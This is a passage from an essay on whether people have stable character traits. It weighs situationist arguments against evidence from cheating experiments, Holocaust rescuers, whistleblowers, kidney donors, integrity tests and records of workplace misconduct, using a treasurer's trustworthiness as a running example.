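This evidence supports Miller only in part. If 40 per cent are honest, 40 per cent cheat a little and 20 per cent cheat as much as they can, no single description fits most people. Markowitz (2021) reports that everyday lying is also uneven, since on any given day most people say they have told no lies, while a few people tell a large share of them. Each participant in the die experiments also faced only one kind of temptation, so the results cannot show whether those who cheated a little would do the same with expenses or taxes.

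Other evidence suggests that honesty is broader than Doris thinks. According to *Who lies?* (2018), earlier studies had established that people who score higher on questionnaires measuring the personality trait Honesty-Humility cheat less in dice experiments. A general questionnaire could not predict cheating at dice if honesty were divided into unconnected local traits.

If Helen has the mixture of motives Miller describes, she probably won't empty the fund. She might travel first class on the charity's business, pay herself for extra hours, or borrow money she means to return. She could do all of these and still think herself honest. A fund of £2 million would give her more opportunities to do them than the old accounts did.

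### Selfishness and cowardice as global traits

Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, argues that situationists overlook traits that lead to good conduct in some situations and bad conduct in others. She imagines a politician who helps people when cameras are present and ignores them otherwise. The politician may be selfish in both situations, since cameras are highly relevant to winning an election even though they have no bearing on whether someone needs help. A situationist might instead credit the politician with a local trait of kindness in front of cameras.

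Kleingeld applies the same reasoning to Milgram's experiment. One participant may have been too cowardly to defy the experimenter, and another too lazy to take responsibility for the decision. Such people would find it easier to disobey an experimenter on the telephone than one standing beside them, so their obedience would vary with the set-up even though their characters stayed the same.

She also cites a 1974 experiment by Clark and Word, in which a man seemed to be getting an electric shock. A very high percentage of people helped when the situation was clear and safe for them, and fewer helped when it was risky or ambiguous. Kleingeld would expect this pattern if most people believe in helping but many are cowardly or lazy. Tom Bates and Kleingeld extended the argument in *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism* (2018), which concludes that global traits may be common once we count vices such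 as laziness, cowardice and selfishness.

This is a good objection to inferring narrow traits from inconsistent moral conduct, but it is much weaker as evidence that most people have these vices. Kleingeld acknowledges that one observation cannot establish that someone is selfish, and that researchers would have to follow the same people over time, which they have hardly ever done. She also accepts that mood and pleasant smells sometimes influence people in ways that neither reasons nor global traits explain.

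The die experiments are evidence against describing most people as selfish. Nobody could catch the participants in the 2013 experiment, yet about 80 per cent did not take all the money they could. Bates and Kleingeld might reply that a selfish person also enjoys feeling honest. But then a selfish person would behave much like someone with Miller's mixed trait, and the two accounts would differ mainly over how bad a trait has to be to count as a vice.

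If Helen is selfish, she has been honest because the trustees check, and she will take whatever she safely can from the fund. If she is cowardly, she may be too frightened to steal at all, but she would probably give in if the charity's chairman pressed her to lend the money to his failing business. The trustees would need different safeguards for these two vices, but her ten years of clean accounts do not show which she has, if either.

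### Calling people virtuous

In *Character as Moral Fiction*, Alfano accepts that most people lack robust virtues but thinks we have reason to attribute virtues to them anyway. He argues that children who are told they are hard-working become more studious, and that adults who are told they are generous become more generous. He proposes that this happens because the person begins to identify with the trait and because she believes others now expect her to live up to it. The praise therefore has to be public, and plausible enough for her to believe.

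Alfano calls the result *factitious virtue*, meaning a simulation of virtue. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that acting in accordance with virtue is different from acting from virtue. The difference also affects predictions of conduct. A treasurer who has come to see herself as honest still has a reason not to steal when nobody would find out, but one who only wants to meet other people's expectations does not.

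The trustees could thank Helen for her honesty at the annual meeting before they hand over the fund. Alfano's proposal implies that this would make her less likely to steal. It is compatible with any of the other accounts, because it leaves open how likely she was to steal in the first place. His examples are also about studying and giving, and a compliment may not work as well against the temptation of £2 million.

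Labelling makes character harder to judge. If people call Helen honest in order to make her so, their praise is no longer good evidence that she is.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Alfano gives some reason to think that how people act with small sums indicates how they would act with large ones. He cites experiments with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith found no significant difference in behaviour between games for $10 and games for $100. Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth multiplied the stakes by 25 and found only a slight change.

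These results are only mildly reassuring about Helen. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject a greedy offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to make a fair offer. Helen would face no opponent with that power. In the paid games where leaders could take money from followers, more leaders took extra when the most they could gain tripled.

The trustees could learn more from occasions when nobody checked. Suppose Helen alone counted the cash at ten summer fairs, and someone can now work out what the takings should have been. The accounts of character predict different results for those fairs, and for a study that followed many treasurers from small budgets to large funds.

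| Account | Cash at the fairs | Treasurers followed into bigger posts |
|---|---|---|
| Local traits | May be complete or not, whatever the checked accounts show | Taking small unchecked sums is a poor guide to taking from a large fund |
| Mixed traits | Small amounts missing, where she had an excuse | Those who took a little before take modest, excusable amounts again |
| Selfishness | As much missing as she could safely hide | Those who took when it was safe take far more when there is more to take |

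To test Alfano's proposal, the researchers would also have to praise a randomly chosen half of the treasurers for their honesty and compare the two halves.

Missing cash would be stronger evidence that Helen is dishonest than complete takings would be that she is honest. Alfano compares a virtue like honesty, which allows few lapses, to a double-headed coin. A single toss that lands tails proves that the coin is not double-headed, but a single toss that lands heads is only weak evidence that it is.

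Complete takings would still be some evidence that Helen is honest. Suppose treasurers divide like the participants in the die experiments, with 40 per cent honest, 40 per cent who cheat a little and 20 per cent who take all they can. If all of them behave well when someone checks, ten years of checked accounts do not change the chance that Helen is honest. Now suppose those who cheat a little would leave the cash alone at half of the fairs, and those who take all they can would never do so. If the takings from one fair were complete, the chance that Helen is honest would rise from 40 to 67 per cent. Complete takings from several fairs would raise it further.

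This calculation assumes that a person who is honest with the takings from a fair is also honest with £2 million. Miller's account partly supports this assumption, since the same motives would affect the person's conduct in both situations, but Doris rejects it.

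## What rescuers, whistleblowers and moral exemplars show

Doris and Miller both allow that a few people have real virtue. Small laboratory temptations are a poor way to find them, since someone who reports a die roll honestly gives up only a little money. Other researchers have started with people who risked or gave up a lot to do good, such as those who hid Jews from the Nazis, reported wrongdoing at work or gave a kidney to a stranger. If these people share traits that others lack, some virtue may well hold under pressure. An employer or a voter would still want to know whether anyone could have recognised that virtue beforehand.

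### Rescuers and their neighbours

Hiding a Jewish family during the Second World War was a far harder test than any experiment on helping. According to *Embracing the Other* (Oliner, Oliner and colleagues, 1992), discovery in Poland meant death for rescuers and their families, and help usually lasted for weeks, months or years. Even by generous estimates, no more than one in 200 people living under Nazi occupation were rescuers.

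The largest study of rescuers, Oliner and Oliner's *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), compared them with people who had not helped. Westhues (1996), in a review of the book, reports that the Oliners interviewed 406 rescuers whose actions Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, had verified, and 126 non-rescuers of similar age, sex, education and wartime location. The Kirkus Reviews notice of the book mentions a third group, 150 survivors whom rescuers had saved.

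Rescuers were more likely than non-rescuers to have had friends of different classes and religions, and to have come from close families in which parents explained rules instead of relying on physical punishment. They remembered learning from their parents to care for others, while non-rescuers more often remembered learning obedience and how to get on economically. The Oliners summed up the difference as *extensivity*, a tendency to feel attached to people outside one's own circle and responsible for them. The political scientist Kristen Monroe reached a similar view from her own interviews. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* quotes her as writing that altruists saw themselves as "part of all mankind rather than as members of any particular group".

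Many of the Oliners' rescuers had already received honours, which may have changed how they saw themselves. Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, avoided this problem by asking survivors to name rescuers whom nobody had yet recognised or interviewed. They tested 80 of these rescuers, who by then lived in the United States and Canada, and 73 bystanders, most of whom had lived on the same street as a rescuer. They also tested 43 people who had left Europe between 1935 and 1939 and so never had the chance to help or refuse. The interviewers gave everyone seven personality measures before mentioning the war. The table shows average scores on four of them.

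| Measure | Rescuers | Bystanders | Prewar emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 34.3 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| Empathic concern | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 |
| Willingness to take risks | 25.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Altruistic moral reasoning | 10.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

This study is more informative than a simple comparison of rescuers and bystanders because it also included emigrants. A formula combining all seven scores had trouble telling bystanders from emigrants, but a similar formula correctly classified 84 per cent of the rescuers and 99 per cent of everyone else. The rescuers therefore seem to have been the unusual group.

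These differences are very large by the standards of personality research. The gap in social responsibility between rescuers and bystanders corresponds to a correlation of about .71, compared with Mischel's usual ceiling of .30. But Midlarsky and colleagues studied two groups of nearly equal size. In a population where one person in 200 is a rescuer, the same gap would correspond to a correlation of about .14, because most people with high scores would still not be rescuers.

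### Who got into the samples, and when

The interviews took place in 1991, almost fifty years after the rescues. Midlarsky and colleagues acknowledge that risking one's life for others may have changed the rescuers more than most events change people. Facing History & Ourselves, an educational organisation, describes how some rescuers began with a small act of help, came to see themselves as people who help, and then did more. A woman who spent two years feeding a family in her attic might have ended the war with more empathy and a stronger sense of responsibility than she began with.

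The rules for choosing rescuers also guaranteed part of the result. Midlarsky and colleagues accepted only people who had expected no reward, which excluded anyone who hid Jews for money. People chosen for unselfish motives are likely to score well on tests of unselfishness. Their scores are still some evidence of consistency, because the tests covered more than rescue, but they cannot show how much of the rescuing came from good character.

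A more serious problem for the claim that virtue holds under pressure is that the sample includes only rescuers who succeeded. Someone they helped had to survive to name them. Someone who took in a family, lost her nerve after a month and turned them out would probably not be on the list. We therefore cannot learn from these studies how many people started to help and then gave up.

The Oliners' interviewers also asked rescuers about their motives only in the 1980s, long after the rescues. In a chapter of *Embracing the Other*, Zuzanna Smolenska and Janusz Reykowski sorted the motives reported in these interviews into three kinds. Some rescuers had responded to a particular person in front of them, such as a mother with a child. Others had followed a norm, often one their church or family taught, and others had acted on a principle such as justice. Smolenska and Reykowski thought that many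 rescuers had mixed motives, and that the mixture could change as a rescuer got to know the people she was hiding.

If they are right, some rescuers' virtue was more robust than others'. Rescuers who followed a group's norm often needed the group's continuing support, much as Merritt argued that virtues depend on a person's social surroundings, while those who acted on principle did not and come closest to Aristotle's ideal. It is hard to know how many rescuers were of each kind, because a person looking back over forty years may describe a confused decision as a matter of principle. Magda Trocmé, who helped hide thousands of Jews in the French village of Le Chambon, said "There was no decision to make". She may have been accurately describing a settled character, or the decision may have seemed obvious to her only long after it had turned out well.

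### Being asked to help

Most rescuers began helping after someone approached them. Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* reports that the request usually came from a friend or acquaintance, or a friend of a friend. Yad Vashem's *The Face of the Other* adds that in most cases the persecuted person took the first step. Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The Importance of Being Asked*, reanalysed data on people who did and did not rescue Jews, and found that a direct request made rescue much more likely. Few of those asked refused.

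A situationist can take this as evidence that many bystanders had never been asked to help. *Altruism*, an earlier paper by Varese and Yaish on the same data, concluded that the altruism we observe does not show how much people are capable of. Smolenska and Reykowski's interviews suggest why a request could make such a difference. Most non-rescuers knew about the persecution, and many were horrified by it, but they formed no idea of what they could do. A request gave people a definite task, such as finding a hiding place or false papers.

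A defender of character can answer that people whose lives depended on the reply did not ask for help at random. Varese and Yaish found that Jews tended to approach people they knew or to use go-betweens they trusted. They suggest that rescuers were asked because they had already signalled their willingness to help. On this reading, being asked was partly a consequence of having a good character.

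Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of people asked to help agreed. If half the population would have agreed, willing people must have been 19 times as likely as unwilling people to be asked. If only 5 per cent would have agreed, willing people must have been 361 times as likely. It seems very difficult to judge acquaintances accurately enough to reach a ratio of 361, so a low rate of refusal would suggest that more people were willing to help than did.

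However, the low rate of refusal may come from how the Oliners' institute, which supplied the data, chose its sample. The sample contained about three rescuers for every non-rescuer, whereas occupied Europe had about 200 non-rescuers for every rescuer. Suppose two-thirds of rescuers and 5 per cent of non-rescuers were asked for help. In a sample like the Oliners', 98 per cent of those asked would have helped, compared with only about 6 per cent in the whole population. Non-rescuers also had a motive to forget a refusal, or to hide it from an interviewer.

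A sample like this can still show that rescuers were asked for help much more often than non-rescuers. That finding is more secure than the claim that few refused, but it does not establish how far being asked led people to help, and how far those asking were good at choosing people who would.

*Roots of Moral Courage* concludes that values learned in childhood, not circumstances, determined who became a rescuer. It relies partly on a 2007 study by Stephanie Fagin-Jones and Elizabeth Midlarsky, in which personality measures correctly classified 96 per cent of 79 rescuers and 73 non-rescuers. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because accurate classification shows that the two groups differed in 1991, but not what the non-rescuers would have done if a frightened neighbour had come to the door.

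### People who report wrongdoing

Experiments avoid the problem of choosing people by what they did, because researchers recruit participants before anyone has acted. In a 2012 study, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange asked 149 Dutch students to write a message encouraging others to join a seemingly dangerous experiment on sensory deprivation. A form explained that research should not expose participants to psychological harm. Students who thought the experiment broke this rule could report it to an ethics committee by ticking a box and putting the form in a mailbox.

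| What students did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 77% |
| Refused | 14% |
| Reported the experiment | 9% |

The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4 per cent expected to comply. As in Milgram's experiment, people's confidence in their own character was a very poor guide to how people behaved.

The researchers learned little from personality scales about who would comply, refuse or report, since none of the differences was statistically significant. But Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, point out that some of the correlations were medium-sized. Only about 14 students reported the experiment. If whistleblowers scored half a standard deviation higher than everyone else on some trait, a study with so few of them would detect the difference less than half the time. The experiment is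 good evidence that reporting was rare, but the lack of significant differences is only weak evidence that personality had no effect on who reported.

A smaller experiment tried to use religion to encourage reporting. In *Can religion motivate people to blow the whistle?*, 85 business students in Karachi each saw another person, who was working for the researchers, cheat on an intelligence test. Some students had first gone through a religious condition and the rest a neutral one. The researchers found no significant effect of religiosity on whether students reported the cheat, though 85 people are again too few to rule out a modest effect.

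Evidence from real workplaces suggests that whistleblowing depends largely on circumstances and partly on personality. Marcia Miceli and co-workers (2012) studied how employees reacted when they thought their organisation was doing something wrong. According to the British Psychological Society's account, their reactions depended on whether they had enough evidence, whether their co-workers dismissed their concerns, and whether they thought they had the leverage to change anything. Fischer et al. add that people with a proactive personality, meaning a tendency to take the initiative in changing their surroundings, were also more likely to report wrongdoing, with a medium-sized correlation. However, being proactive does not necessarily indicate good character, since the same trait could help someone carry out a fraud.

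Some parts of good character, such as loyalty, may even discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) had people write about a time they had witnessed something unethical. Those who had reported it said that fairness mattered more to them than loyalty, and those who had kept quiet said the reverse. Some may have chosen their reasons afterwards, but Dungan and colleagues also found that people became more willing to report after being led to endorse fairness instead of loyalty. An employer who promotes his most loyal staff may therefore be promoting people who would not report him.

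Researchers have little chance of testing this on typical cases. Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) note that wrongdoing is usually hidden, so outsiders can hardly observe the dispositions of employees who expose it, and still less of those who know and stay silent. Researchers studying whistleblowers most need the silent employees as a comparison group.

### Award winners and kidney donors

For their book *Some Do Care* (1992), Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans whom expert nominators considered outstanding moral examples. Many of them felt little conflict between what they wanted and what they believed was right. In this they resemble Aristotle's virtuous person more than his person who does right by force of will. But the nominators had looked for people whose actions matched their ideals, so the interviews were likely to find such people. The study also had no comparison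 group.

In 2007, Lawrence Walker and Jeremy Frimer compared 50 winners of Canadian awards, half honoured for bravery and half for years of caring service, with 50 similar people who had won no award. In interviews about their lives, the winners described more security and support in childhood and told more stories in which something good came of a bad event. Winning an award may encourage people to remember their lives this way. In a later analysis with William Dunlop, Walker and Frimer found that a large group of the winners, mainly those honoured for bravery, had fairly ordinary personalities. One brave act may therefore reveal less about a person's character than years of service do.

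Researchers can test kidney donors soon after the act, without relying on distant memories. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, studied 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others. The sample included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, along with people who had donated other organs or bone marrow, done humanitarian work or won medals for heroic rescues. Five of the six groups scored higher than a comparison group of 207 adults on Honesty-Humility, the trait also associated with less cheating in dice experiments.

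Some of the participants also completed a task that had nothing to do with organs or emergencies. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, ending with someone they barely knew, and chose between keeping money and giving it up for people at different places on the list. Rhoads and colleagues described the choices with the formula

*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is how much the participant would give up for that person, *V*₀ is the starting value, and *k* measures how quickly generosity falls with distance. If *V*₀ is $80, someone with a *k* of .05 would give up about $13 for the hundredth person, while someone with a *k* of .01 would give up $40.

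Generosity fell more slowly with social distance among people who had given a kidney to a stranger than among the comparison group. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute for a broad moral trait, because giving up an organ and dividing money are very different situations. But choosing sums of money on a screen is an easy test, and the 27 people with medals for heroic rescue did not differ reliably from the comparison group on it. A donor also decides calmly over a long period, with doctors who want to be sure she is willing. Her donation shows great generosity, but it is weaker evidence of how she would act under hostile pressure.

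The studies also differ on which traits matter. Holocaust rescuers scored much higher than bystanders on empathic concern, yet the altruists in Rhoads and colleagues' study did not score unusually high on the same kind of scale. Different acts may require different traits, or years of rescue may have increased the rescuers' empathy.

Rhoads and colleagues also tested people only after they had acted. They doubt that donors were simply describing themselves as altruists are supposed to be, because donors' answers did not match the public's expectation that altruists would be more outgoing, conscientious and agreeable, as well as more honest and humble. This reasonably answers the worry about self-image, but donating may still have changed the donors. To settle that, researchers would have to test hundreds of thousands or millions of people and wait ten years or more for a few of them to do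 something extraordinary.

### Recognising them beforehand

Suppose someone had tested 10,000 people before the war with Midlarsky and colleagues' formula, and it had worked as well as it did in 1991. About 50 of them would later become rescuers, and the formula would pick out 42 of those. It would also pick out about 89 of the others, so only about a third of the people it selected would become rescuers. Some of the 89 might have helped if somebody had asked them.

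Even this estimate is optimistic. Midlarsky and colleagues tested the formula on the same people they had fitted it to, and its 99 per cent accuracy for non-rescuers means one mistake among 112 people. The true error rate could easily be nearly 5 per cent, in which case only about one in 12 of those selected would become rescuers. Rhoads and colleagues tested their own formula on a fifth of their participants, whom they had left out when fitting it. It would score a randomly chosen altruist above a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 76 per cent of the time. That is useful, but far from enough to find the roughly one American adult in a million who gives a kidney to a stranger each year.

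Past conduct would not have identified the rescuers either. The Oliners wrote that most of them "had done nothing extraordinary before the war nor afterwards". Perhaps they had the virtue all along, but nothing before the war had called for it. If so, nobody who knew them then could have been sure they had it.

The trustees deciding whether to give Helen control of £2 million need her to be honest enough not to steal from the fund. That much honesty is probably much more common than the courage to risk one's life by hiding a family of strangers for two years. But the trustees have to judge Helen before she controls the money, whereas the studies of rescuers, award winners and donors measured people's traits only after they had acted.

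## Predicting serious misconduct at work from tests and past conduct

Helen's trustees have the same problem as any employer filling a job that involves money. Many employers give applicants a written honesty test. Researchers can study these tests more directly than they can study rescuers, because they can score people first and then see who misbehaves. They have also followed people with a record of wrongdoing into later jobs.

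### What integrity tests ask

An integrity test is a questionnaire designed to identify applicants who are likely to steal or otherwise misbehave at work. *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used these tests, mainly to hire shop assistants and other less skilled staff. Interest in the tests had grown after a 1988 federal law stopped most private employers from using lie detectors.

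Overt tests contain direct questions about dishonesty. OTA's examples include "Do you think it is stealing to take small items home from work?" and "How easy is it to get away with stealing?" Some also include questions about what the applicant has stolen in the past. Personality-based tests are meant to measure broader traits, such as reliability and conscientiousness, through questions whose purpose is disguised. Applicants may have to answer "How often do you blush?" or say whether it is true that "you love to take chances".

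### How well the tests predict misconduct

A test's *validity* is the correlation between its scores and the conduct it is supposed to predict. In a predictive study, people take the test and researchers record their conduct later. In a concurrent study, researchers measure conduct at about the same time as the test, often by asking the test-takers what they have done wrong.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 correlations in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992) and published the results in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). After upward adjustments for imperfect measurement, the average validity for predicting misbehaviour at work was .47, well above Mischel's usual ceiling of .30, but validity varied greatly with the type of evidence.

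| What researchers compared with test scores | Validity |
|---|---|
| All measures of misbehaviour | .47 |
| Misbehaviour that people admitted | .58 |
| Misbehaviour that others recorded | .32 |
| Applicants' later recorded misbehaviour, overt tests | .39 |
| Applicants' later recorded misbehaviour, personality-based tests | .29 |
| Applicants' later detected theft, overt tests | .13 |

The last figure matters most to an employer who fears theft, and it is less than a third of the overall average. Misbehaviour in the other rows could include lateness and absence as well as stealing. In surveys from the early 1980s that OTA reproduces, between 65 and 82 per cent of retail, hospital and factory workers admitted to things like taking long lunches or doing sloppy work. A test can be fairly good at identifying people who will take long lunches and still be poor at identifying people who will commit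 serious theft.

The tests look better than they are when judged against people's own admissions of misconduct. Among employees who took an overt test and also reported their own misbehaviour, test scores and admissions correlated at .99. This suggests that the two were measuring almost the same thing, perhaps how willing people were to say discreditable things about themselves. The correlation is not evidence that the tests predict later conduct, though Ones and colleagues took it as evidence that they measure what they should.

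Records of detected theft have the opposite fault: they miss thieves who are never caught. This usually lowers the correlation. Ones and colleagues calculated that even if measures of detected theft were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the estimated validity only from .13 to .20. But their calculation treats missed thefts as random error. OTA points out that the thieves who do best on the test may also be the best at avoiding detection, so the true validity could be lower than the observed figure.

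### The dispute over the publishers' data

Companies that sell integrity tests have done much of the research on them. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) therefore included only the 104 studies that met professional standards. They estimated the tests' validity for predicting misbehaviour at .32 overall. It was .42 when people reported their own misbehaviour, .15 when the evidence came from employee records, and .11 when it came from other people's reports. For predicting job performance, the average validity was .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by others.

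The lower estimates drew several replies. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis used only part of the available evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues argued in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012) that its cautious conclusions came from its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 per cent of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their standards.

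In 1992, Ones and colleagues checked for bias by comparing published with unpublished results and found almost no difference. This doesn't rule out bias, because test publishers also wrote many of the published studies. The gap between .27 and .12 is good reason to distrust the publishers' figures for job performance. The dispute matters less for misconduct that someone else detected, because Ones and colleagues' figure of .13 for theft is close to Van Iddekinge and colleagues' .15 for employee records.

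Researchers later revised the statistical adjustments behind such estimates. If a company hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores will be similar, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers adjust for this by raising their estimates. In work first published in 2022, Paul Sackett and his co-authors found that researchers had often made large adjustments to concurrent studies, which test current employees, when little or no adjustment was needed. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, give the revised validity of integrity tests for job performance as .31, down from .41. Validity varies so much between settings that they expect it to be below .05 in about one in ten. These figures are for job performance, so they do not replace the estimates for theft.

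### Faking

Applicants can fake these tests, because the best answer to a question like "How often do you tell the truth?" is easy to guess. Ones and colleagues reply that the applicants in their predictive studies had a strong reason to fake, and that the tests still predicted their later behaviour. Some applicants probably did answer dishonestly. Scores on overt tests correlated with admitted misbehaviour at .99 among employees but only .46 among applicants, and Ones and colleagues suggest that applicants were less willing to admit it.

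Their reply is reasonable for ordinary applicants and common misbehaviour, but less reassuring about someone who plans a large theft and prepares for the test as carefully as for the crime. Such people are too rare to affect an average correlation much.

Questions about past theft can also penalise honesty. OTA gives the example of a thief who lied on his first test and later reformed. If he tells the truth on a second test, his score may go down.

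### When serious misconduct is rare

Even if nobody faked their answers, a test would make many mistakes, because serious misconduct is uncommon. Suppose a company tests 1,000 people and hires them all. The test flags 200 of them. Later, 30 of the 1,000 commit serious misconduct, including 15 whom the test flagged.

| | Serious misconduct | No serious misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 185 | 200 |
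| Passed | 15 | 785 | 800 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The test helps predict offending, since people who failed it were four times as likely to offend as those who passed (7.5 per cent against 1.9 per cent). But 92.5 per cent of those who failed did not offend, and half the offenders had passed. The correlation between failing the test and offending is .13.

In the largest of five studies that OTA reviewed, an employer tested 3,790 people and hired them whatever their score. It later dismissed 91 of them for dishonesty, of whom 75 had failed the test and 16 had passed. But in all, 2,220 people had failed the test, and the employer never caught 97 per cent of those people doing anything dishonest.

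Some of those 2,145 people were no doubt thieves who were never caught. If the company caught only one thief in ten, regardless of whether the thief had passed or failed the test, then about 750 of the people who failed were thieves and the other 1,470, about two-thirds, were innocent.

Ones and colleagues think critics make too much of these errors. An employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away anyway, and will hire fewer dishonest people by using any valid test than by choosing at random. In the imaginary company, hiring only people who passed would reduce the number of offenders from 30 to about 19 per 1,000 hires. To hire 1,000 people, the company would have to test 1,250 and reject 250, about 231 of whom would never have offended.

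That may be worthwhile for the company, but much of the harm falls on the rejected applicants. OTA adds that calling someone dishonest carries more stigma than calling her slow at arithmetic. If her scores are stable, she may also fail every employer's test and be turned down repeatedly for misconduct she would not have committed.

Someone filling a single post faces a different choice again. If Helen failed this test, the trustees should raise their estimate of her chance of serious misconduct from 3 to 7.5 per cent. They might reasonably want more safeguards, but would have no good reason to think she was a thief.

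### People with a record of misconduct

Past misconduct is usually a stronger warning than a low test score. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They defined misconduct as regulatory and criminal offences, dismissals after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. In an average year, 0.6 per cent of advisers had a new case of misconduct. Among advisers with a case in one year, 11 per cent had another a year later, about 4 per cent in the fifth year, and 1.5 per cent in the ninth.

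Bad luck cannot explain this pattern, because 27 per cent of the advisers with any misconduct on record had more than one case, and chance alone would have produced about 2 per cent. Some cases in the first year or two may have been further complaints about the same events, but that is unlikely to explain a raised risk nine years later.

Some firms tolerate more misconduct than others, so Egan and colleagues also compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county and year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were still 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new case, so the firm's general culture cannot explain the whole difference. But an adviser may keep the same vulnerable clients or sell the same risky products year after year, so part of the consistency in conduct may come from the work.

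Employers did punish misconduct. Nearly half of the advisers left their firm within a year of a new case, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that employed more people with similar records.

Police officers show a similar pattern. Grunwald and Rappaport's *The Wandering Officer* (2020) covers 98,000 officers who worked for nearly 500 Florida agencies over thirty years. In an average year, about 3 per cent of the state's officers had previously been fired from a police job. These officers were more likely to be fired from their next job than new recruits or experienced officers who had never been fired. According to TribLive, Grunwald told the Washington Post that they were fired about twice as often as others. They also drew more complaints about their moral character.

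This comparison could understate the risk, because another agency had agreed to hire these officers and they may have been the best of those who had lost their jobs. It could also overstate the risk, because they tended to move to smaller agencies with less money, and their new supervisors may have watched them more closely. Grunwald and Rappaport also could not establish exactly why each officer had lost his job.

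Misconduct in private life also helps predict misconduct at work. In 2019, John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana studied this link using leaked customer data from Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. Police officers and financial advisers who had used the site were significantly more likely to have committed misconduct at work. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used it were more than twice as likely as other companies to engage in corporate misconduct.

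The link between deceiving a spouse and deceiving investors is harder for John Doris to explain than repeated misconduct by advisers, because the two situations are very different. The link does not show that dishonesty is the shared trait, since people who like taking risks might do both. A person's absence from the leaked data is also weak evidence of fidelity, because most affairs do not begin on the website the data came from.

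Criminal records are a less consistent guide. Dylan Minor, Nicola Persico and Deborah Weiss (2018) found that employees with a record stayed in their jobs longer than other employees, but also found some evidence that those in sales committed more misconduct. Jennifer Lundquist, Devah Pager and Eiko Strader (2018) followed recruits to the American armed forces, some of whom needed special permission to enlist because of a serious offence. Those who needed it were no more likely than others to leave for poor performance, and they were promoted faster. The forces had screened each of them closely before admitting them, so the result may not apply to everyone with a conviction.

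Old convictions also predict less than recent ones. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) studied people first arrested in New York State in 1980. For those arrested for robbery at 18, the risk of a new arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age after 7.7 years without one. A robbery at 18 therefore probably doesn't help an employer predict the conduct of a 40-year-old who hasn't been arrested since.

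### Why a clean record says less than a bad one

Egan and colleagues' figures also allow an estimate of how much a clean record lowers an adviser's expected risk of misconduct. About 7 per cent of advisers have a record. If their yearly risk is 2.4 percentage points higher than other advisers' and the overall average is 0.6 per cent, the risk is about 2.8 per cent for advisers with a record and 0.4 per cent for those without. A record therefore raises the estimated risk to nearly five times the average, while a clean record lowers it by less than a third. Because most advisers have clean records, they would still commit about two-thirds of new misconduct.

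A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty when misconduct is more likely to be detected. Suppose one clerk in ten is a thief, and each year an employer has a 5 per cent chance of catching any given thief and a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing any given honest clerk. A single accusation raises the chance that a clerk is a thief from 10 to 85 per cent, but ten years without one lower it only to 6 per cent.

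If the employer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a thief each year, ten clean years would leave only about one chance in 9,000 that the clerk was a thief. But if there was nothing worth stealing, or no way of noticing a theft, the chance would stay at about 10 per cent. The same is true of a clerk who would steal £2 million but not £200, because she behaves honestly as long as the sums are small. Helen's ten clean years cannot rule out that she is such a clerk.

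### Promotion to a position of much greater trust

An employer could find out whether a test predicts conduct after promotion by testing people, promoting them regardless of score, and following them for years. Companies are unlikely to choose chief executives this way. The US Office of Technology Assessment found that employers used integrity tests mainly for jobs below management, so there is little direct evidence about people who go on to hold a lot of power.

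Ones and colleagues found that the tests' average validity for predicting misbehaviour was .68 in complex jobs, compared with about .40 in simpler ones. They suggest that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more opportunity to misbehave, which fits the idea that weak situations reveal character. But they call this explanation speculative, and the .68 figure comes from only 21 correlations and 2,246 people. Complex jobs also don't necessarily involve much power.

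Some studies start with executives and managers who have already been convicted. In 1993, Judith Collins and Frank Schmidt compared 365 people in American federal prisons for white-collar crimes with 344 people who held positions of authority. The prisoners had stronger tendencies to be irresponsible and disregard rules. In 2006, Gerhard Blickle and colleagues compared 76 German white-collar prisoners with 150 working managers. The prisoners were more narcissistic, more interested in pleasure and less self-controlled, but they were also more conscientious.

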